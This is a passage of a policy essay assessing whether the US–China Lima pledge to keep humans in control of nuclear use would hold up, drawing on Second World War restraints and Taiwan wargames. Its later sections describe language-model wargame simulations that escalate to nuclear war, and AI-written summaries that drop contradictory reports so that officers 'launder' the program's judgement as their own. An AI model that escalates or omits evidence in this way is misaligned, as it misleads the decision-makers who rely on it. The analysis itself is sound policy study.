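Deterrence may also explain why Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other. Leaders in both countries feared gas attacks on their own cities, and German advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too. Italy and Japan used gas against opponents who could hardly retaliate, as deterrence would predict. But Britain and Germany also feared the bombing of their cities, and that fear did not stop either from bombing the other's. The German submarine campaign is easier to reconcile with deterrence, since Britain was already blockading German trade and had little left to threaten.

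Legro also mentions public revulsion at a weapon and leaders' fear of losing political support as reasons for restraint. Several of these explanations apply to an episode in July 1944, when Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study using gas on German cities. They advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate with gas and partly because they doubted it would be decisive. Churchill gave way and complained of having to fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

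### Scoring the Lima statement

Five features help explain these results: how useful the forbidden act is, whether a government fears retaliation, how clear the line is between permitted and forbidden acts, whether others would detect a breach, and what the military wants. The table gives each feature a score from 0 to 2, based on rough judgement, where 2 favours the pledge's survival. It omits the military talks because they did not forbid an act.

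| Pledge or limit | Act has little use | Fear of reply | Clear line | Visible breach | Military reluctance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 detargeting | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Wording survived, with a reported breach in 2002 |
| 2015 commercial hacking | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Hacking fell, but Washington alleged a breach by 2018 |
| Submarine rules | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Failed |
| No bombing of cities | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Failed |
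| No battlefield gas in Europe | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Largely held |
| Lima statement in peacetime | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Not yet known |
| Lima statement in war | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Not yet known |

The statement scores 2 on usefulness in peacetime and 1 in war. In peacetime, a leader gains almost nothing from automatic launch. In war, a strike on the leadership is more likely, but predelegation (giving commanders launch authority in advance) would still provide most of the same benefit.

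The Biden–Xi statement scores 0 on fear of reply. If Germany had used gas in the Second World War, Britain could have retaliated by gassing German cities. If one country automated its nuclear launches, the other could copy the system, but that would not punish anyone. The United States would answer a Chinese nuclear launch with a nuclear strike whether a person or a machine had ordered the launch, so the threat of retaliation deters the use of nuclear weapons but not their automation.

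The Lima sentence scores 1 for clarity. Thomas Schelling thought "no gas" had worked as a limit partly because it was simple, while a rule permitting some gas would have raised questions about how much and where. A ban on machines deciding to use nuclear weapons is almost as simple, but the Lima sentence requires human control without defining it.

The Lima statement scores 0 for a visible breach because an automatic launch rule could stay secret for years, whereas soldiers would have recognised a gas attack within minutes. One advantage of this secrecy is that a hidden breach would not provoke retaliation, although a false rumour of one might. The stray bombs that fell on London in August 1940 could not be hidden, and they led to a raid on Berlin.

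In peacetime, the statement matches what both militaries prefer. American commanders have said repeatedly that people must make the final decision. The State Council Information Office describes China's nuclear command as "highly centralized" and says its units strictly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission. Governments would say such things in any case, but the Chinese Communist Party has good reason to mean them because it has spent decades guarding its control of the army.

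The wartime score is lower because of how the forces now train. Legro's work suggests looking at the kind of war a service prepares for, and China's Rocket Force is training to fire before enemy missiles land. Officers who spend their careers trying to launch faster may come to see a human check as a delay. For now, this pressure for speed mostly affects early warning, which the Lima statement probably does not cover.

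The features do not seem equally important, so adding up the scores would be misleading. The submarine rules failed even though they were clear and breaches were visible. Fear of retaliation did not save the limit on bombing. Gas was less useful than the weapons in those two failed cases, and the armed forces were less keen on it. The Lima statement does best on those same two features, so it has a better chance of lasting than its lack of enforcement suggests. Both scores fall in a war, so its chances are worse then.

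### How far five cases can be trusted

The table has only five past cases, while five features that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways. Several explanations will fit so few results equally well. The three wartime cases are also not independent, since they come from one war and largely from the same governments, and Hitler had a say in all of them.

Legro's three limits are useful to compare because governments had discussed all of them before the war and the results differed. But they are little help in judging limits that nobody thought to discuss, which may include most of the ways AI could affect a nuclear decision. Among the American and Chinese promises, people remember the one on detargeting because governments kept repeating it, while promises that both sides forgot are harder to find. The surviving examples may therefore make such promises look more durable than they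 are.

None of the wartime limits concerned nuclear weapons. Governments had months to see a limit weakening and decide how to respond, but a mistaken automatic launch would not give them that time.

Hindsight has probably influenced the scores as well. Gas is easier to call militarily doubtful now that we know Europe's armies fought for almost six years without it. In 1939 many people expected gas to be used, and Britain had handed out about 38 million gas masks by the time the war began. An observer scoring the same three limits that September might well have given the limit on gas the worst chance of holding.

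## What studies of a Taiwan war imply for the statement

A war over Taiwan would be the hardest test of the Lima statement. Evidence about such a war comes from wargames and from analyses of how the two countries' forces would fight. In the main games, players used nuclear weapons deliberately, usually because they were losing. A government could therefore keep humans in control of nuclear use, as the Lima statement promises, and still start a nuclear war. Analysts worry more about mistakes, which the games were not designed to produce.

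### Fifteen invasions in 2028

*Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2024) describes the most detailed public study, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and MIT ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. They ran it 15 times, with 85 players from government, the armed forces, think tanks and universities. Teams played the regional military commanders of the United States, China and Japan, and each turn covered three and a half days. The researchers varied how freely American forces could strike the Chinese mainland and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons.

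Players had to ask their national leaders for permission to fire nuclear weapons. The researchers played those leaders and approved every request, because they wanted to see as many nuclear wars as possible, but they did not tell the players this.

Eight of the 15 games included direct nuclear strikes, and China's team struck first in seven of them. Separately, three China teams exploded a nuclear weapon at high altitude, where it kills nobody directly but produces an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts electronics. Those bursts did little to bring about a settlement or a wider nuclear war.

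| First direct strike | Response | Games | How the war ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | United States withdrew | 2 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| China | United States attacked Chinese nuclear forces | 1 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| China | United States attacked cities or targets inside them | 3 | General nuclear war |
| China | United States attacked Chinese troops on Taiwan | 1 | Return to the pre-war position |
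| United States | China retaliated with its surviving missiles | 1 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| None | None | 7 | China withdrew in five, kept part of Taiwan in one and reached no result in one |

All seven Chinese nuclear strikes came when the invasion was failing. China's teams did well at first, but between the third and fifth weeks they lost so many landing ships that they could no longer supply the troops ashore. Some players feared that a mass surrender could bring down the Communist Party. Cancian and colleagues call a nuclear strike in this position "gambling for resurrection". Twelve China teams reached such a crisis, and five of them did not launch a direct strike.

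The American team that struck first had misread the war. The United States and Japan typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week, which shocked many players, but the referees thought these losses were normal and expected the Americans to recover. The team fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces, which would probably have killed at least 10 million people immediately. China still had enough missiles to kill several million Americans and obtain a favourable settlement.

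In all eight games, people recommended the first strike and other people approved it, so each of those strikes would have complied with the Lima statement.

### A game that the United States was losing

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, got almost the opposite result in October 2025. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes a single game in which 15 players, split into American and Chinese teams, advised their national leaders. It began three weeks into an invasion in 2030. China was winning throughout and never seriously considered using nuclear weapons first. In the last of four turns, with its missiles and jet fuel nearly gone, the American team attacked Chinese air bases, some of them on the mainland, with a mix of nuclear and conventional weapons.

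Keay and Peters see this as evidence against the idea of gambling for resurrection. The American team was trying to destroy Chinese air power, and the survival of the US government was not at stake. But the losing side still struck first, as in the CSIS-MIT games. The two studies differ mainly over which side would be losing, which depended largely on their assumptions. Cancian and colleagues used a combat model that tends to wear down China's landing fleet. The Heritage game began with American stocks of some munitions and fuel below 40% of what the forces needed. Its scenario also assumed that China had already abandoned its no-first-use policy.

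Keay and Peters then gave data from the game to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, and had it simulate the war 100 times in each of four versions. *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports that in the version closest to the original game, the United States used nuclear weapons first in about 5% of runs and China in about 15%. Catastrophic escalation followed in 2%. In another version, the United States attacked the invasion force with nuclear weapons early on, and a general nuclear exchange followed in 13.7% of runs. That figure is odd, because 100 runs should give a whole-number percentage.

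These percentages are not forecasts. One model controlled both countries, so the simulation could hardly reproduce one government's misunderstanding of the other. Its data also came from a single game with a particular set of shortages. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes similar simulations of a 2030 war over Taiwan as meant for exploration, not prediction.

Matlin (2026) goes further in *Position*, arguing that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. One reason is that a model's text can determine both what a player attempts and what happens next in the simulation. Keay and Peters, by contrast, want American planners to use such simulations extensively.

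### What the games could not test

The CSIS-MIT researchers did not try to estimate how likely nuclear war is. Cancian (2025), in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, repeats that eight nuclear wars in 15 games do not mean the chance of nuclear war is about one in two. Real political leaders might refuse a commander's request, but nobody in the games could. Only about a quarter of the players on the China teams were China experts, and the specialists who took part disagreed about whether Chinese leaders would gamble.

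The games are also a poor test of command and control. Each turn covered three and a half days, so the games could not reproduce a decision that has to be made within ten minutes of a warning. The researchers who played the national leaders were always available, so no commander had to act after losing contact with them. A board showed China's warheads and missiles, colour-coded by readiness, which gave the players a much clearer picture of their nuclear forces than a government under attack would have.

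Still, players attacked systems that nuclear and conventional forces share. American teams sank Chinese submarines that carried nuclear missiles, hit shared command posts and destroyed nuclear warheads while attacking conventional missiles. One team deliberately attacked China's nuclear forces and its leaders. Cancian and colleagues found that none of these attacks made a China team seriously consider a nuclear response. When Chinese weapons destroyed American warning satellites, the American teams retaliated in space but did not consider using nuclear weapons.

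This is evidence against the fear that any attack on a shared system would start a nuclear war. But China's players always concluded that enough of their missiles had survived, and the game board must have made that conclusion easier to reach. The losses were also modest, and Cancian and colleagues accept that larger ones might have produced different results.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) reported on two earlier games. In one of them, China hit Guam with a low-yield nuclear weapon after American attacks on its mainland. In the CSIS-MIT games, by contrast, conventional strikes on the mainland never led a China team to seriously consider nuclear use.

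### From a destroyed radar to fear of a first strike

The warnings about entanglement, the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces, concern dangers that leaders cannot see. American commanders might want to stop the DF-26, a Chinese missile that can reach Guam and carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. To let their bombers through, American forces might first destroy a large radar that helps Chinese air defences but also watches for ballistic missiles. If they then attacked a DF-26 base, they could destroy launchers with nuclear missiles, because crews cannot easily tell the two kinds apart from a distance.

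Both attacks make sense in a conventional war, but Beijing could see them as preparation for a nuclear strike, since an attacker planning one would also want to disable China's radars and destroy its missiles. If a satellite warning then indicates launches from the United States, officers can no longer use the disabled radar to check it.

Chinese leaders might respond by fitting warheads to more missiles and sending mobile launchers into the countryside. Even if they meant this only as protection, American intelligence would see the movement and have to consider whether China was about to fire. If American aircraft started hunting the launchers, Beijing would have even more reason to think the United States was trying to disarm it.

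Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, argues that a conventional war could raise such fears in China, partly because leaders at war tend to interpret threats pessimistically. China might then see limited nuclear use as its least bad option. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment made a related argument in 2018, focusing on the satellites, radars and communications that support the missiles. He called one danger "misinterpreted warning", in which a country mistakes a conventional attack on these systems for preparation for a nuclear one.

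Acton's main example was the American satellites that warn of a nuclear attack. They also detect the launch of conventional missiles, so China would have a good military reason to disable them. According to Cancian and colleagues, American officials have told their Chinese counterparts that attacking the satellites would cross a red line. Chinese strategists reply that satellites that help direct attacks on conventional targets are legitimate targets.

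Dennis Blair, a former commander of American forces in the Pacific, thinks these warnings are exaggerated. In 2015 he put the likelihood of a nuclear crisis between the two countries at "somewhere between nil and zero". Talmadge criticised that remark in a 2018 essay, reprinted in Al Majalla's *Beijing's Nuclear Option*. Talmadge argued that the usual American way of fighting, with early strikes deep inside enemy territory, could lead to nuclear escalation if used against China. Blair replied in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018) that Talmadge had ignored the very high threshold for nuclear use.

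An American president could lower the risk by ruling out attacks on missile bases and large radars. But in the CSIS-MIT games such limits depended on the scenario, and Cancian and colleagues advise against ruling out strikes on the mainland, because these were militarily useful and never provoked a nuclear response. Their recommendation depends heavily on this lack of a nuclear response, which the games were poorly suited to test, at least for strikes on shared radars.

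### Chinese confidence and American options

Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel examined Chinese military writings and interviewed Chinese strategists for a 2019 article. They found that Chinese strategists were confident a war with the United States could stay conventional, but doubted that anyone could control escalation once either side had used a nuclear weapon. China's plans for its nuclear forces dealt only with retaliation, and China had no tactical nuclear weapons.

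This gives Chinese leaders a strong reason not to start a limited nuclear war, which counts against Talmadge's fear that they might see one as the least bad option. But it also supports her, because leaders who are confident that a war will stay conventional may pay too little attention to how it could go nuclear, and may attack an American warning satellite without expecting a dangerous reaction. Cunningham and Fravel made this point themselves. They also found that Americans were more worried than the Chinese about accidental escalation, but more hopeful about keeping a nuclear war limited.

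China's forces have changed a great deal since then. Cancian and colleagues assumed that China would have about 840 warheads in 2028, against about 1,550 for the United States. With that many warheads, Beijing should worry less about losing a submarine or a few launchers than it would have in 2017, which weakens Talmadge's argument about attacks on missiles.

Attacks on sensors may worry Beijing more, however, because the silo missiles it is preparing to fire on warning are much less useful without working radars and satellites. China barely needed those radars when it planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, but a strike on one could now threaten part of its deterrent.

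American thinking has changed too. Talmadge (2019) described an American preference for being able to limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack, through missile defence and strikes on China's nuclear forces, so that Beijing would believe Washington would accept more risk in a crisis. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, came close to acknowledging that neither country can escape the other's retaliation. He said that, since both have nuclear weapons, nobody will be able to "absolutely dominate" (Liang 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*).

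According to an NBC report that Liang cites, a Pentagon review of nuclear strategy will put less emphasis on limiting damage. If Beijing believes this, it should be somewhat less inclined to see a destroyed radar as the start of a disarming attack. Beijing may doubt it, because the United States is also building the Golden Dome missile defense system. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that Washington would not necessarily give up its existing ability to limit damage from China (*Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026).

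The review is also looking for more limited nuclear options, which probably means more weapons of shorter range and lower yield. Colby wants options that fall between doing nothing and destroying the world. Admiral Correll, the head of Strategic Command, argues that a variety of launchers would discourage an enemy from using nuclear weapons in the region, partly by leaving it unsure what forces the United States had there. That uncertainty would also make early warning harder, because a Chinese officer who saw a missile or bomber approaching would have less idea whether it was carrying a nuclear weapon.

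If Cunningham and Fravel's findings still hold, Washington is also preparing for a kind of limited nuclear war that Beijing doubts can stay limited. An American president might order a few small nuclear strikes and expect a measured response, while Chinese leaders might see the first explosion as the start of a much larger war. The Lima statement requires both governments to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people, but those people may have opposite ideas of what using them would mean.

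### Fewer minutes and fewer sensors

Leaders are likely to have the least time to decide when nuclear weapons are close to the fighting. According to The Morung Express' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026), Colby warned that leaders in a regional war might have extremely little time, and that one side could mistake a military move for preparation for a total attack. Keay and Peters want the United States to acquire nuclear-capable intermediate-range missiles, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has recommended new tactical weapons, including ground-launched ones.

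A ballistic missile fired from 2,000 kilometres away would land in roughly 12 minutes. If a warning took the reported three to four minutes to reach a Chinese command centre, leaders would have about eight minutes left to discuss it, decide and send an order. Deciding that quickly would not breach the Lima wording, because a person would still decide. But human control could mean little in practice, since leaders might not have time to question a recommendation before approving it.

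Leaders who found eight minutes too short to decide could set a rule in advance, such as firing if both satellites and radars reported at least 100 missiles. Having officers apply the rule would be consistent with the wording of the Lima statement. But letting software apply it and send the launch order by itself would breach the statement on its most natural reading, which is that a person has to order each use at the time.

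Some nuclear decisions in a Taiwan war would be less rushed. The China teams in the CSIS-MIT games watched their invasion fail for weeks before they asked for nuclear weapons. Time pressure is therefore a greater danger when a country responds to a warning than when it considers striking first.

Damaged sensors would not violate the wording either, because the Lima sentence requires no particular kind of evidence. But they would make the human decision worse. As the earlier probability example showed, an alarm that is almost certainly false in peacetime can be very hard to dismiss in a war without a second sensor to check it against.

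Partial damage to China's warning systems may be more dangerous than their complete loss. A Chinese leader with no working satellites or radars would get no warning to act on and would have to wait for evidence of nuclear explosions, as China long planned to do. A leader with a single damaged satellite network would still get alarms but have little way to check them. But losing all warning would make leaders fear a surprise attack on themselves, giving them another reason to delegate authority.

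A government might also turn to an automatic launch system, like the Soviet Perimeter but without a human crew. That would breach the statement, and damaged sensors would make such a system even riskier.

### When commanders cannot reach the leader

A strike on a communications centre that serves conventional units could cut forces off from their leaders even if no one was targeting nuclear command. So could a cyberattack or an electromagnetic pulse like those in three of the CSIS-MIT games. An attack could also target the leaders themselves. In one game, the American team hit Chinese leadership targets with conventional weapons, and the researchers continued to respond on Beijing's behalf.

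Predelegation is the obvious remedy, and it has a long history in the West. President Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the late 1950s. Cancian and colleagues note that American Cold War strategy in Europe deliberately relied on the risk that tactical nuclear weapons would go off without a presidential order. The Soviet Union was supposed to find this threat more believable than a promise that a president would sacrifice American cities for European ones.

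A similar problem could arise over Taiwan. Colby (2026) warns in *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* that an adversary may well have more resolve than the United States in conflicts near its own territory. In the Heritage game, China's team repeatedly ignored American nuclear threats because it did not believe them. Predelegation would be one way to make such threats more credible.

Keay and Peters recommend that Washington consider bringing back "pre-selected and/or pre-delegated targeting policies". They do not say whether this means only choosing targets in advance or also letting commanders fire without a new order. Only the second would be full predelegation, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon plans to adopt it. But smaller weapons on ships, aircraft and forward bases would put more units where an enemy could cut them off.

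China's position is harder to judge. Cancian and colleagues found no sign that it had stopped keeping many warheads in central storage, and estimated that bringing the whole arsenal to full readiness would take about a month. Most China teams in their games began this process. In a real war, it would give many more officers custody of complete weapons, often on mobile launchers that are hard to reach. It is not publicly known whether those officers could physically fire the weapons without a code from Beijing.

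Predelegation would be consistent with the Lima wording but would remove much of what most people would expect from the promise. A brigade commander might know only that the radio is dead and that something has exploded nearby. Leaders could preserve more of the promise by requiring two officers in separate places to agree, or by allowing officers to act only after a confirmed nuclear explosion. These conditions would leave the officers with a real decision but also give an enemy time to destroy the weapons before they could be used.

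### Software that sorts the war

People would be most tempted to use AI when they had too much information to process. A theatre commander in a Taiwan war would have to follow hundreds of aircraft and ships, failing satellites, cyberattacks and conflicting reports. New limited nuclear options would add to the problem, because a president would need help from people or AI to compare them. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggests that human advisers might not be well prepared to help. In a game at CGSR's workshop, the American and allied players had no agreed framework for choosing what to do beyond a 2006 concept of deterrence.

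The worst American decision in the CSIS-MIT games was an attack on China's nuclear forces by a team that mistook ordinary early losses for defeat. A program that compared those losses with thousands of simulated wars might have prevented the attack by showing that the Americans would probably recover. But the program would have needed a realistic model of the war, and the CSIS-MIT and Heritage games show how much the model can affect the predicted outcome.

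It is also unclear whether AI would make a crisis team more aggressive. In December 2024, the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University compared human and AI advisers in a simulated Taiwan Strait conflict. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* reports that the humans consistently raised the stakes and were willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. NSI also found that the AI offered recommendations on nearly every issue, while the humans concentrated on a few large decisions.

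That result contrasts with the heavy use of nuclear weapons in Payne's simulations. But the NSI report covers one game, and the crises in Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026) are between invented powers with roughly Cold War forces. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also had AI players represent two fictional nuclear powers, which had a border dispute. They acknowledge that the causes of AI escalation are still unknown. Without knowing the causes, a military cannot safely assume that a model that was cautious in one exercise will be cautious in a war.

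A false summary can also influence a nuclear decision long before anyone mentions nuclear weapons. In the case Biddle retells, the AI-written report about a Chinese ship led American forces to prepare an interception in peacetime. During a war, a similar report might misidentify a conventional missile unit as a nuclear one preparing to fire. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports that specialists worry that decisions about nuclear and conventional targets are becoming harder to separate.

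Each side would also have to guess how the other's software was interpreting data from the war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* finds that gaps in intelligence about an enemy's algorithms make escalation more likely only once conventional fighting has begun. Washington can tolerate not knowing how a Chinese warning program would classify an American bomber in peacetime, but that uncertainty could matter a great deal if dozens of bombers were approaching the coast during a war.

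Using AI in this way would not breach the Lima statement as long as a person gave the order. It could still undermine the promised human control more than short deadlines or damaged sensors would, because a leader would know if a radar had failed but might not know that the software had left a contradictory report out of a clear, confident summary. Matlin lists "decision laundering" among the dangers of AI wargames, and the phrase would also describe officers in a command post passing on a program's judgement as their own.

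The American policy of 2022 offers more protection here, but an officer who must handle hundreds of machine-written summaries a day could comply with it without properly checking any of them.

### Why leaders would keep the order

Leaders at war also have strong reasons to give nuclear orders themselves. Limited nuclear use makes sense only if a government can stop after the first strikes and bargain. In the one CSIS-MIT game where the United States answered a Chinese nuclear attack by striking Chinese troops on Taiwan, both sides accepted a return to the pre-war position. An automatic system might have kept firing, as might an officer authorized in advance to launch who did not know that talks had begun.

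Both teams in the Heritage game avoided attacking cities and preferred military targets, a choice that also requires tight control. American planners who want more limited options therefore have a reason to protect human decision-making, even though the weapons they want could leave less time for it.

Chinese leaders also have political reasons to keep control of nuclear use themselves. Most of the China specialists in the CSIS-MIT games thought that Beijing would find nuclear attacks on people in Taiwan abhorrent, because it regards them as compatriots. A party leader willing to order such an attack would want to choose the moment, the target and the explanation rather than leave them to a missile brigade. Some China teams kept nuclear warheads off their missiles during the war to show that they did not intend to use them.

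History supports this up to a point. Nuclear powers have fought many conventional wars since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. Cancian and colleagues expect that political leaders would more often restrain their commanders than push them towards nuclear use. The limits that countries broke in the Second World War mostly forbade something militarily useful, whereas letting a machine make a nuclear decision would usually give a leader little advantage.

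AI Frontiers argues that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. The CSIS-MIT wargames are weak evidence for this, because their players escalated to general nuclear war without AI rushing or misleading them.

A leader's wish to keep control is a more reliable safeguard for a first strike than for retaliation. A leader who expects to be killed cannot keep the decision to retaliate, and must either leave it to officers or risk no response. Even then, the leader is more likely to delegate to officers in advance than to rely on automatic launch, as the earlier comparison of the two suggested. American and Chinese commanders could make that choice less urgent by leaving each other's leaders and nuclear communications off their conventional target lists. But they would give up some military advantage, and neither side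 could be sure that the other had done the same.
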